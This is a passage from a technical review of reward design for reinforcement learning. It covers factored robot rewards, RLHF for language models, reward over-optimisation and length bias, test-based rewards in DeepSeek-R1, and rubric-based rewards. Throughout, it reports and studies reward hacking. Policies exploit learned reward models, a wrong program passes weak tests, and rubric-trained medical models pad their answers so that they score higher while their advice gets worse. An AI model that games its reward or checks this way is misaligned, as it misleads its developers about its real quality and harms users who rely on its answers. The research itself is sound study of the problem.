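| Hand removed, green dot added | 0.614 |

Most of the gain came from removing the hand, and the dot added very little. Agreement with time order is also a weak test of a reward. The researchers later trained a real robot to open a drawer, and the reward with the dot led to a higher success rate than the other two. However, the robot only had to learn how far to reach before grasping.

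Filling in the background takes 13.6 seconds per image. Ten seconds of video at ten images per second would take about 23 minutes to process, so the method is too slow to provide rewards while a robot is moving. It also doesn't produce a list of factors, because the reward still comes from an image, apart from the position of the dot.

### Factors without names

Factors can be useful even if nobody knows what they mean. When a reward is a weighted sum, a robot can store the factor totals that a policy accumulates and reuse them when the weights change. Researchers call these stored totals successor features. For an action a in state s, they are

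ψ(s, a) = expected value of φ₁ + γ·φ₂ + γ²·φ₃ + …

where φ₁ is the list of factor values one step later, φ₂ the list two steps later, and so on. The expected return is w·ψ(s, a), each weight multiplied by its total and added up. If the delivery robot has stored the totals for trip B, it can work out the trip's new return when the collision weight changes, without making the trip again. As *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, this works for any reward that is a weighted sum of the stored factors.

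Learning the factors from pixels at the same time is harder. The standard method trains a network so that

ψ now = φ next + γ·(ψ next)

holds at every step. With γ = 0.9, the network can output φ = 1 and ψ = 10 for every image, because 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The equation then holds perfectly, although the factors carry no information about the image. Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way*, prevent this by training the network to predict returns from the actual rewards. These differ between states, so a constant output no longer fits. In mazes and simulated robot tasks, all learned from pixels, this matched or beat more complicated remedies.

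*TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) learns the factors from recordings of behaviour, without rewards, and prepares policies for many possible settings of the weights. When a designer later labels some recorded states with rewards, linear regression finds the weights that fit best, and the system returns the matching policy. On 65 tasks, it matched or beat earlier methods, especially when learning from pixels. But as with hand-chosen factors, no setting of the weights can make up for something the learned factors don't capture.

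A designer can also start with a finished reward and split it into parts. Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, look for parts that an agent can collect separately. They train one policy to collect each part. For two parts, the split gets a score of

(part 1 collected by policy 1 + part 2 collected by policy 2) − (part 1 collected by policy 2 + part 2 collected by policy 1)

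Suppose two corners of a room each give a reward of 1, and an agent can reach only one of them. If each part contains half of every reward, each policy collects half a point from each part, and the score is 1 − 1 = 0. If each part contains the reward from one corner, each policy collects one point from its own part and none from the other, and the score is 2 − 0 = 2.

In a grid with a reward in each of its four corners, the method split the reward into four parts, one for each corner. On three Atari games, where it learned from screen images, the parts mostly gave reward in different regions of the screen. Training sometimes failed by leaving a part with no reward, so the researchers ran it four times and kept the best result. The method also requires an environment that researchers can reset to any chosen state. Since the parts always add up to the original reward, the method can't recover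 anything the original left out.

None of these three methods produces named factors, so a designer who reads that factor 12 has a weight of −0.3 cannot tell from it what the robot will avoid.

### What naming factors gains and loses

Named factors can greatly reduce the data needed, as the results for taught factors and ELEMENTAL suggest. But Mehta and Losey found that this depends on the list of factors being complete. In their experiments, simulated people taught three tasks to a real robot arm, and they compared their network with methods based on factors, including the one by Bobu and colleagues. When the robot knew all the factors, those methods did as well as the network or better. When one or more factors were missing, the network did better than a method that learned them from feature traces, even when that method had ten extra traces for each missing factor.

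This conflicts with the 2021 results, possibly because the networks were trained differently or because each team tested its own method. Mehta and Losey's network compares each human input with slightly altered versions of the same motion, so it also gets many comparisons from little data. In another test with only six human inputs per task, the network did about as well as a method that was given every factor, so naming factors doesn't always reduce the data needed.

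Leaving out a factor can make extra data harmful, not just wasted. In another experiment, 500 simulated people cared about three factors, but the robot had only two of them. A method that learns weights from a demonstration and comparisons got worse as it received more answers, because it fit every answer using only those two.

Ni and colleagues try to avoid this by adding a learned reward to the named factors. A language model writes code for the factors, and a network learns the rest of the reward from images. Both use a VLM's comparisons of videos, which help choose between versions of the code and train the network. One of their tasks is hammering a nail. A reward for the nail's position doesn't specify which end of the hammer should hit it, and some policies trained on the simulator's success signal learned to strike with the handle. In ten simulated tasks, the two halves had different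 strengths, as these six show:

| Task | Named factors only | Image reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button (success) | 59% | 9% | 100% |
| Hammer a nail (success) | 54% | 49% | 98% |
| Insert a peg (success) | 88% | 36% | 100% |
| Fold a cloth (score) | −0.32 | −0.14 | −0.10 |
| Straighten a rope (score) | 18.6 | 19.0 | 20.6 |
| Carry water (score) | −35.8 | −33.2 | −30.0 |

Named factors worked better for these rigid objects, and the image reward worked better for cloth, rope and water, which are hard to describe in a few numbers. Using both was best on all six tasks. The VLM's comparisons were correct in 51.5% of cases and wrong in 15%, with no preference in the rest. The researchers made the simulation easier by hiding the robot arm from the reward model and giving the policy exact positions.

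Adding the network makes the reward harder to read, since a designer can inspect the factor code but not the part the network learns. How much this matters in practice is unclear. When Bobu and colleagues showed participants a 3D picture of each factor the robot had learned, most agreed that it was the right one. But the researchers asked only for opinions and didn't test whether the pictures helped participants find mistakes.

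## Learning a reward from text, and rewarding by written checks

A computer can read text exactly, so a few lines of code can count the words in an answer or find a name in it, without a camera or detector. This makes text look easier to reward than images, but nobody has found a formula that turns such counts into a measure of whether an answer is helpful.

Researchers often scored summaries with ROUGE, a formula that measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Suppose the person wrote "The firm cut 200 jobs." The accurate summary "Two hundred employees lost their positions" shares no words with it, while the false summary "The firm cut no jobs" shares four out of five. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) instead trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries. People judged summaries produced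 by optimising this model to be better than those produced by optimising ROUGE.

### From comparisons to InstructGPT

The method came from work on robots and games. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to two groups who independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011. Some early versions fitted weights to hand-chosen factors. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* dropped the factors and fitted a neural network to people's choices. About 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which they saw no clear way to write a reward.

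The comparisons had to continue during training. When the researchers collected them only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. A fixed image classifier causes the same problem for a robot arm.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of web text. Here the language model is the policy, the user's prompt is the observation and the response is the action. Each response receives a single reward and ends the run, so discounting has no effect.

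About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. This is efficient because ranking nine responses gives 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 comparisons. The researchers used the comparisons to train a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which reads a prompt and a whole response and outputs one number. They fitted it with the Bradley–Terry formula, as one would fit the delivery robot's weights.

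In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to raise the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. π(y|x) is the probability that the language model now gives to that response, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning began. The second term penalises the model for drifting away from its starting point. Suppose a response has 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and training has made each of them 10% more likely. The logarithm of the ratio is then 100 × log 1.1, or about 9.5, and with β = 0.02 the response loses 0.19 points. Averaged over responses, this logarithm is called the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

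The full objective also rewards the model for predicting ordinary text from its original training data. Without this term, the model got somewhat worse at standard language tests.

The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Part of the improvement over GPT-3 came from the imitation step. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only to imitate their examples in 73% of comparisons, which is a better measure of what the learned reward added.

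The reward model predicted 72% of choices by the contractors whose rankings it had learned from, and 70% of choices by others. But the contractors agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so disagreement between people accounts for much of the error. The model learned the average taste of a small group, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this is not the same as human values in general.

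### Over-optimisation

The penalty for drifting exists because a reward model is reliable only for text similar to what people have compared. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when optimisation goes too far. This would normally require a huge number of human judgments, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, optimised language models against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

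The smaller model's score kept rising during training, but the gold score peaked and then fell. This is called over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking.

Gao and colleagues found simple formulas for the gold score. One applies to best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest:

gold score = d · (a − b·d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With made-up constants a = 1 and b = 0.2, picking the best of 10 responses gives a gold score of 0.90. The best of 1,400 gives 1.25, which is the peak, and the best of 60,000 gives 1.16. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets, and the score again rises and then falls.

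Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The penalty for drifting from the starting model did not change the gold score at a given distance from that model, so it worked like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

A more recent study gives a rule for how far to go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the true improvement grows roughly in proportion to

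√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Letting the language model drift further helps until K reaches about log M. Beyond that, it risks over-optimisation.

Extra data has diminishing returns because the achievable improvement grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%, a factor of √2. The researchers compare the problem to picking the best of many random draws. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9 above it.

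The formula fitted their results closely, including when they added random errors to the labels. But both studies used another reward model's scores as the "true" quality. If that model shares a bias with the ones trained on its labels, such as giving long answers higher scores, these experiments can't reveal it.

### Length bias

The best-documented bias of reward models for text is toward longer responses. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained language models with rewards learned from three sets of preferences, covering general questions, technical questions and conversations. Responses got longer in all three, and their average length on general questions rose from 100 to 230 tokens.

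The researchers then grouped responses by length and measured how much the reward had improved within each group. This improvement made up only 2% of the total gain on general questions, with the rest coming from longer answers. It made up 27% of the gain for conversations and 53% for technical questions, where answers were already close to the length limit.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that uses length alone:

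reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length, set to 156 tokens for general questions, so a response of 78 tokens earns 0.5. This hand-written reward has a single factor. Models trained on it beat the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, and models trained on the learned rewards did so in 58%, 58% and 63%.

Language models judged these comparisons, and they may also favor long answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model did worse on general questions and conversations, even though those responses were longer than the ones produced by training on the formula. Still, a reward model that does no better than a word count has learned very little about quality. The experiments used small models from 2023, so they don't show how large the effect is today.

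*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that ordinary training pushed responses close to the model's maximum output length, and that a penalty for drifting kept them shorter. One likely cause is that people comparing responses associate length with thoroughness. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a term to the reward model's training that discourages it from relying on length, and strengthening this term made the model rank short responses higher. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a small extra model to estimate how the reward depends on length, since the relationship may not be linear, and reports better results on several benchmarks.

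These corrections address only biases that someone has already identified, so any others stay in the reward. A designer who corrects for length is in effect naming a factor and setting its influence by hand.

### Checking answers instead of judging them

A program can check whether some kinds of text are correct. It can compare the answer to a maths problem with a known solution, or run tests to see whether code works. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, relied on such checks to train its reasoning model R1.

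Training began with an experimental version called R1-Zero, whose reward had two factors with equal weight:

reward = accuracy + format

For maths, accuracy is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. For programming problems, the system runs the code on a set of tests. The format factor rewards the model for putting its reasoning between two markers, separate from the answer. The reward doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning.

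The model writes 16 responses to each question. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 have the right format and four are correct, each correct response gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes responses like the four correct ones more likely. If all 16 are wrong instead, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing about accuracy from that question.

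R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training, without any examples of human reasoning. DeepSeek says it avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had found them susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining them would also have taken a lot of computing power and made the process more complicated.

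R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for R1, DeepSeek added a third reward factor, the share of words in the target language. Suppose accuracy and format are worth 1 point each. A correct, well-formatted response with 70% of its words in the target language scores 2.7, while a wrong, well-formatted one entirely in the target language scores 2. With these weights, a wrong answer can't outscore a correct one that has the right format. In a test on a smaller model, the language factor kept the language consistent and left maths scores about the same, but made coding scores slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted the drop because people find the responses easier to read.

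### Where DeepSeek still used learned rewards

Checks did not work for requests such as writing a story, so DeepSeek also used two reward models to train R1. One scored helpfulness and was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier DeepSeek model picked the better response in each pair, and DeepSeek kept preferred and rejected responses similar in length to limit length bias. The other was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

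DeepSeek used these learned preference rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning, because using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking. The paper includes a graph of a run in which the helpfulness reward rose while results on programming problems fell. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern, though they compared the learned reward with a gold model rather than an independent test. The run supports DeepSeek's caution, but it used a reward for helpfulness, so it doesn't show how a learned reward for mathematics would have done.

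*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, adds that the order of the stages mattered, because adding learned preference rewards was feasible only after training with checks had made the model's reasoning solid.

The last stage raised R1's score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers, from 75.6 to 92.3, with small gains in mathematics. Some of the ArenaHard gain may come from similarity between the reward and the test. The helpfulness model learned from a language model's judgments, made with ArenaHard's prompt format, and a language model also judges the answers on ArenaHard.

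R1 dates from January 2025, and its recipe may not match how the leading models of late 2026 are trained. But it shows that a developer can use checks for the tasks that have them and learned rewards for the rest, in the same training run.

### Rewards for software

Software offers more kinds of check than mathematics. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, reviewed more than 50 papers published between 2018 and 2025. They found three sources of reward: tools such as compilers and tests, comparison with a reference text, and learned models. The choice depends mainly on what a computer can verify, as does the point at which the reward arrives:

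| Task | Usual main reward | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Write a program from a description | Whether the program compiles and passes tests | After the whole program, sometimes also after single steps |
| Complete a half-written program | Similarity to the original code, or a related measure | After the completion, or after each token |
| Describe code in words | Word overlap with a reference description | After the whole description |
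| Rank files by how likely they are to contain a bug | How high the faulty file ranks | After the whole ranking |

Running tests gives the most faithful reward, but a program that fails one test and a nonsense program may both get a reward of 0. Designers therefore often add a reward for something easier to satisfy, such as similarity to a reference program, and most commonly combine the two in a fixed weighted sum.

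Such a sum can give a failing program a higher reward than a correct one if the failing program is more similar to the reference. Suppose passing the tests is worth 1 point and similarity, measured from 0 to 1, has a weight of 2. A correct program written in an unusual way, with a similarity of 0.3, earns 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. A copy of the reference with one fatal typo, with a similarity of 0.95, fails the tests and earns 1.9.

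Masud and colleagues recommend counting the secondary rewards only if the program passes. The correct program then still earns 1.6, and the broken copy earns 0. One system they describe, Posterior-GRPO, gives credit for good reasoning only when the resulting code works. The multiplied penalty in the driving system CaRL serves a similar purpose. But the reward becomes sparse again, since a model that never passes the tests learns nothing from the secondary factors.

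The survey includes no experiments of its own, so this advice is based on argument and on what individual systems have done. It also found that papers rarely report how they put different rewards on a common scale, which makes it hard to tell how much a published result depends on the weights.

### Checks as hand-written factors

A check on text is an ordinary reward factor, with a name, a weight and code written by a person. The quantity still has to be extracted from raw text, but this is much easier than extracting it from camera images. DeepSeek had the model put its final answer in a box, where a simple program could find it. Comparing answers still takes some care, because the same answer can be written as 1/2 or 0.5. When DeepSeek selected maths responses for another stage of training, it used software that can do algebra to compare them.

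The reference answers and hidden tests play the same role as privileged state in a simulator. The finished model doesn't need them, but they must be available before training starts, which limits the method to tasks that have them.

Checks can fail by accepting wrong work. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, and the tests use the lists [1, 2, 3] and [4, 9]. A program that always returns the last number passes both tests and earns full reward. If this program is easier to find than a correct one, training will make it more common. The error is systematic, like that of a collision detector that misses bumps from behind, so repeating the same tests won't expose it.

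When DeepSeek prepared programming problems for R1, it had a language model write programs that generate test inputs, including very large ones to catch slow solutions. It threw out any test that known correct solutions failed, then chose tests that caught known incorrect ones. These tests should work well against mistakes that human programmers make, but they may miss a new kind of mistake that a policy finds during training.

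A correct final answer can also come from bad reasoning. R1's training included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each, so a random guess would earn the accuracy reward 12.5% to 25% of the time. Requiring a worked proof would make guessing much harder, but DeepSeek left proofs out because their correctness was hard to determine.

Some checks are too slow to use at scale. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on real software projects because the tests took so long to run, and R1 improved only modestly on such work, solving 49% of problems in a standard benchmark compared with 42% for the company's earlier model. Tests also cover only what their writers thought of, so a program can pass every one and still be insecure or unreadable.

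For writing and other open-ended tasks, DeepSeek concluded that a dependable reward was difficult to build. It relied on examples labelled by people and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

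## Scoring text by separate criteria

No program can test whether a story is moving or whether medical advice suits the patient. But a language model can answer narrow questions about such texts, for example whether the advice says when to call an ambulance. Each answer can then enter the reward as a factor. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as

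r = Σ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, cₖ is one criterion and wₖ is its weight. A language model called the judge produces the score s, which is often just 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is a weighted sum, like the delivery robot's, but a language model measures each factor.

### Fixed questions with fitted weights

In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) had a language model rate every response from 1 to 10 on the same 13 criteria, including helpfulness, factual correctness, detail and readability. The length of the response was a fourteenth factor.

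People had already chosen one response from each pair. The researchers put all the factors on a common scale and used logistic regression to fit the weights to those choices. This is the same Bradley–Terry fit as for the delivery robot, with only 14 weights to learn.

One prompt asked what a person can create with Java. The first response said that Java is for creating applications, and the second said "Robots". The first scored higher by 2.26 on factuality, 2.36 on attention to context, 0.99 on detail and 0.70 on helpfulness, and the two tied on readability. Multiplied by their fitted weights of 0.187, 0.043, 0.235 and 0.246, these differences add up to 0.93. On these five factors alone, the formula gives the first response a 72% chance of being preferred. A designer can also see that factuality contributed the most.

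To test the rewards, the researchers had a small language model write 16 responses to each prompt and picked the one with the highest reward. Claude 2, a model that had played no part in the scoring, compared this response with one drawn at random from the same 16. The table shows how often it preferred the picked response:

| Reward used to pick the response | Assistant conversations | Reddit posts |
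|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| 14 factors, scored by a model of the same size | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| 14 factors, scored by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Ordinary reward model trained on much more data | 82.9% | 61.9% |

The first two rows used the same language model and the same human choices, so the factors helped on conversations, though an ordinary reward model with enough data did about as well as the best set of factors. Splitting the judgment into parts may also matter less than it seems. The picked response won 70.7% of the time when the researchers kept only the question about helpfulness and 74.2% with all 14 factors (both with a standard error of about 3 points). Most of the gain apparently came from asking a general-purpose language model instead of training one on a limited set of choices.

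The factors had a clearer advantage under heavy optimisation. Go and colleagues ran a gold-model test like Gao and colleagues', picking the best of up to 256 responses. On conversations, the rank correlation between the fitted reward and the gold reward was 0.93 for the 14 factors and 0.67 for the ordinary reward model. On Reddit posts, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.06. With so few weights to fit, about 500 human choices were enough for stable results.

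The weights are hard to interpret because the factors overlap, so weight can shift from one factor to another without changing the regression's predictions much. Readability, for example, had a weight of +0.184 when GPT-3.5 scored the factors and −0.120 when the smaller model did. The negative weight probably doesn't mean that people dislike readable answers.

### Finding the questions automatically

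Someone still had to think of the 13 questions. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) automated this step. GPT-4o compared each text with five others and listed features that set it apart. The researchers merged near-duplicate features and dropped any found in fewer than 5% of the texts. They then added features one at a time, each time choosing the one that most helped a smaller language model predict the texts word by word.

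They applied this to 1,000 preferred responses from each of the two datasets and fitted weights much as Go and colleagues had. In the table, accuracy is the share of human choices the reward predicted, and the win rate again compares a picked response with a random one:

| Factors | Conversations: accuracy | Conversations: win rate | Reddit: accuracy | Reddit: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 chosen by experts | 68.9% | 81% | 65.9% | 56.2% |
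| 5 automatic | 63.6% | 83% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| 14 automatic | 65.5% | 82% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| 50 automatic | 68.1% | 80% | 67.9% | 55% |

With 14 factors each, the automatic list matched the accuracy of the experts' list on Reddit posts but fell 3.4 points short on conversations. Using 50 factors raised accuracy on both. The win rates don't follow the same pattern. On Reddit posts, the 50 factors had the best accuracy but the worst win rate. The win rates are less trustworthy here than in the earlier study because GPT-4 scored the factors and GPT-4 Turbo judged the winners, and the two models may have similar biases.

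The method picks factors that help reconstruct a text, which may not be the ones people care about. A text's topic, for example, helps a model predict the words but has little to do with its quality. The regression can give such a factor a weight near zero.

### A separate rubric for each prompt

A fixed list of criteria can include whether a medical answer is correct, but not the correct dose for each question. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore used a different rubric for each prompt. They gave a language model the question and a reference answer and had it write 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a common mistake). They did this for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt.

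One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. An Essential criterion requires the response to recommend about 150 milliequivalents, and an Important one requires it to explain why doctors correct only part of the imbalance at first. A judge can check both by reading the response, without knowing any medicine.

The researchers tried two ways to turn a rubric into a reward. In separate scoring, the judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the combined weight of the criteria met divided by the combined weight of all criteria. Essential criteria had a weight of 1, Important ones 0.7, Optional ones 0.3 and Pitfalls 0.9. In joint scoring, the judge reads the response and the whole rubric, then gives a single score from 1 to 10.

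They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each kind of reward and compared the results with simpler rewards, including a 1-to-10 score from a judge that saw no rubric. Joint scoring gave the best results overall. Its relative gains over the 1-to-10 score were up to 31% on HealthBench, a test made of health conversations, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Using the same four generic criteria for every prompt gave worse results than using prompt-specific rubrics.

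Part of the gain came from the reference answers. A smaller experiment on HealthBench separates the two effects:

| | Judge scores without a rubric | Judge scores with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 23.9% | 32.0% |
| Reference answer available | 31.7% | 35.9% |

In the right-hand column, the model that wrote the rubric received the reference answer, but the judge did not. Rubrics written by physicians led to a score of 34.8%, about the same as rubrics a model wrote with a reference answer. In another run, removing the importance labels raised the score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%, so there is no sign that the labels helped.

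The HealthBench results need some caution because HealthBench also scores answers against a rubric, and the same language model judged answers in both training and testing. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more convincing, since a multiple-choice test has no rubric to exploit.

### Different answers with the same total

Separate scoring has a problem that better criteria don't solve. Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever, and the rubric has three criteria:

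- The response says when to seek emergency care (5 points).
- It explains how to take the baby's temperature (3 points).
- It mentions giving fluids (2 points).

Response A meets only the first criterion and earns 5. Response B meets only the other two and earns 3 + 2 = 5. Both get the same reward in training, though most parents would be better off with A.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, propose using the pattern of verdicts as evidence of quality instead of adding up points. They call their method Rubric Response Theory, after item response theory, which examiners use to estimate a student's ability from right and wrong answers. The chance that a response of quality z meets a criterion is

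P(met) = Φ(a·(z − b))

where b is the criterion's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance rises with quality. Φ is the cumulative bell curve, so Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. The method assumes that quality follows a bell curve centred on 0, finds the most probable z given all the verdicts, and uses this z as the reward. A neural network predicts a and b from the prompt and the wording of the criterion, and it keeps learning from new verdicts during training.

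For the fever rubric, suppose all three criteria have a difficulty of 0. If the emergency criterion has a discrimination of 2 and the others have 0.5, the most probable quality, assuming a standard bell curve, is about +0.22 for A and −0.22 for B, which breaks the tie in A's favour. But if all three have a discrimination of 1, A gets −0.28 and B gets +0.28, because B met more criteria.

The calculation doesn't use the 5, 3 and 2 points. A criterion counts for more if it helps to tell good responses from bad ones, which isn't the same as being important. The method also assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality. If including a safety warning has little to do with how good a response is otherwise, that criterion will have little influence, however much the designer cares about it.

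The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on four sets of rubrics. Its responses met 73.4% of the criteria on average with the standard weighted sum and 75.1% with Rubric Response Theory, a gain of 1.7 points. The method did especially well on criteria that the untrained model usually missed, and the responses were shorter. But each result comes from one training run, and two other models did not show the same gain, with differences of −0.2 and +0.1 points. The test counts criteria met, so it doesn't measure improvements that the rubrics don't cover.

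### Higher scores and worse answers

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with the usual weighted sum and measured the result in two ways. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's own criteria for each conversation, which resemble the rubrics used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

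Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In pairwise comparisons, two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's answers in 66% and 94% of cases. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had found the same reversal earlier. Judges with a rubric preferred its trained medical model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without one preferred the original on 78.4%.

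The trained model wrote answers about four times as long as before. Told "My baby has a fever", it produced almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including one against burying the referral in a long text. The researchers then edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to see how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model can therefore more than offset the loss from missing advice by naming a few relevant items without analysing them.

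The obvious explanation is length, but limiting the length barely helped, and neither did changing the weights:

| Medical model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, scored jointly | 34.9 | 36.7 |
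| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The researchers ruled out several other explanations. A judge from another developer ranked the methods in nearly the same order. A penalty for drifting from the original model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning. The training data did not cause the problem either, because a model that only imitated the example answers released with the data scored 66.3 on appropriateness.

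Their remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort the criteria into two to five groups that match the stages of a consultation. A group earns its points only if the response meets every criterion in it and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. If all three fever criteria were in one group, A and B would both earn 0. But when the researchers put the whole rubric in a single group, every response in about two thirds of the batches got the same reward, so the model could learn nothing from those batches.

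ProRubric recovers only 10.8 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum lost. Points still add up across groups, so adding material still raises the score, and the answers remain about three times as long as the untrained model's. In medicine, scoring the original list jointly did just as well without regrouping. Gunjal and colleagues had earlier also found joint scoring better than a weighted sum.

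*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* attributes the problem to rubrics that leave out important failures, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up separate verdicts. Both may be right, since changing only how the verdicts are combined recovered about a third of the loss, and missing criteria could explain some of the rest.

The effect of the weighted sum also varied by subject. Appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in creative and other writing, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish. Language models graded all of these answers, so clinicians and other readers still need to confirm the results. Even so, they weaken the case for rubrics in medicine, because Gunjal and colleagues reported their largest gain on HealthBench's own criteria.

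*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries a different remedy, leaving out some criteria at random during training. It measures reward hacking by having a stronger judge grade the same responses on the same criteria. This can show where the training judge was too generous, but it can't detect problems that the rubric doesn't cover.

### What people still decide

When a language model writes the criteria, people no longer have to write thousands of rubrics, but they still make many of the decisions. Gunjal and colleagues told the model how many criteria to write, which aspects of quality to consider and what counts as Essential. They chose the four numerical weights, the judge and the method for combining verdicts. They also supplied a reference answer for each question, though stronger language models can write these too.

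The designer also needs to check whether "yes" is good or bad for each criterion. Their separate scoring assumes that a pitfall is worded so that "yes" is good, as in "The response avoids misinformation". But one of their published examples begins "Does not mention the risks", where "yes" is bad. If the designer overlooks this, training will reward the mistake.

Some newer systems revise the criteria during training. In their survey, Shan and Shao describe one that replaced "Ensure mathematical accuracy" with a criterion stating that the answer is 144 and giving the figure it follows from. More specific criteria are easier to check, but they warn that when the rubric and the model change together, mistakes in one can reinforce mistakes in the other.

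People also decide what counts as success. *Rubricon* (2026) trains a model on 1,204 HealthBench prompts with rubrics that a language model wrote and refined, then grades the model on 500 other prompts with rubrics written by experts. Without the experts' rubrics, the researchers would have had to use automatic rubrics to judge how well automatic rubrics work. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) consider it an open problem to show that criteria measure what they are supposed to measure.

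According to Shan and Shao, GLM-5's developers defined criteria for chat and role-play, including creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues. DeepSeek reports using rubric-guided data for hard-to-check tasks in V4, a later model than R1.

### Rubrics compared with a single learned score

The evidence on accuracy favours rubrics when human choices are scarce, as the results of Go and colleagues suggest, but it is weaker when those choices are plentiful. Gunjal and colleagues compared their rubrics with scores from a prompted judge, not with a reward model trained on human preferences, so their gains don't show whether rubrics are better than such a model. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that single scores are structurally inadequate, and cites a proof that any finite, fixed set of criteria misses some possible true reward entirely. But that proof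 is a case of the missing-factor problem, and it counts against rubrics at least as much as against single scores.

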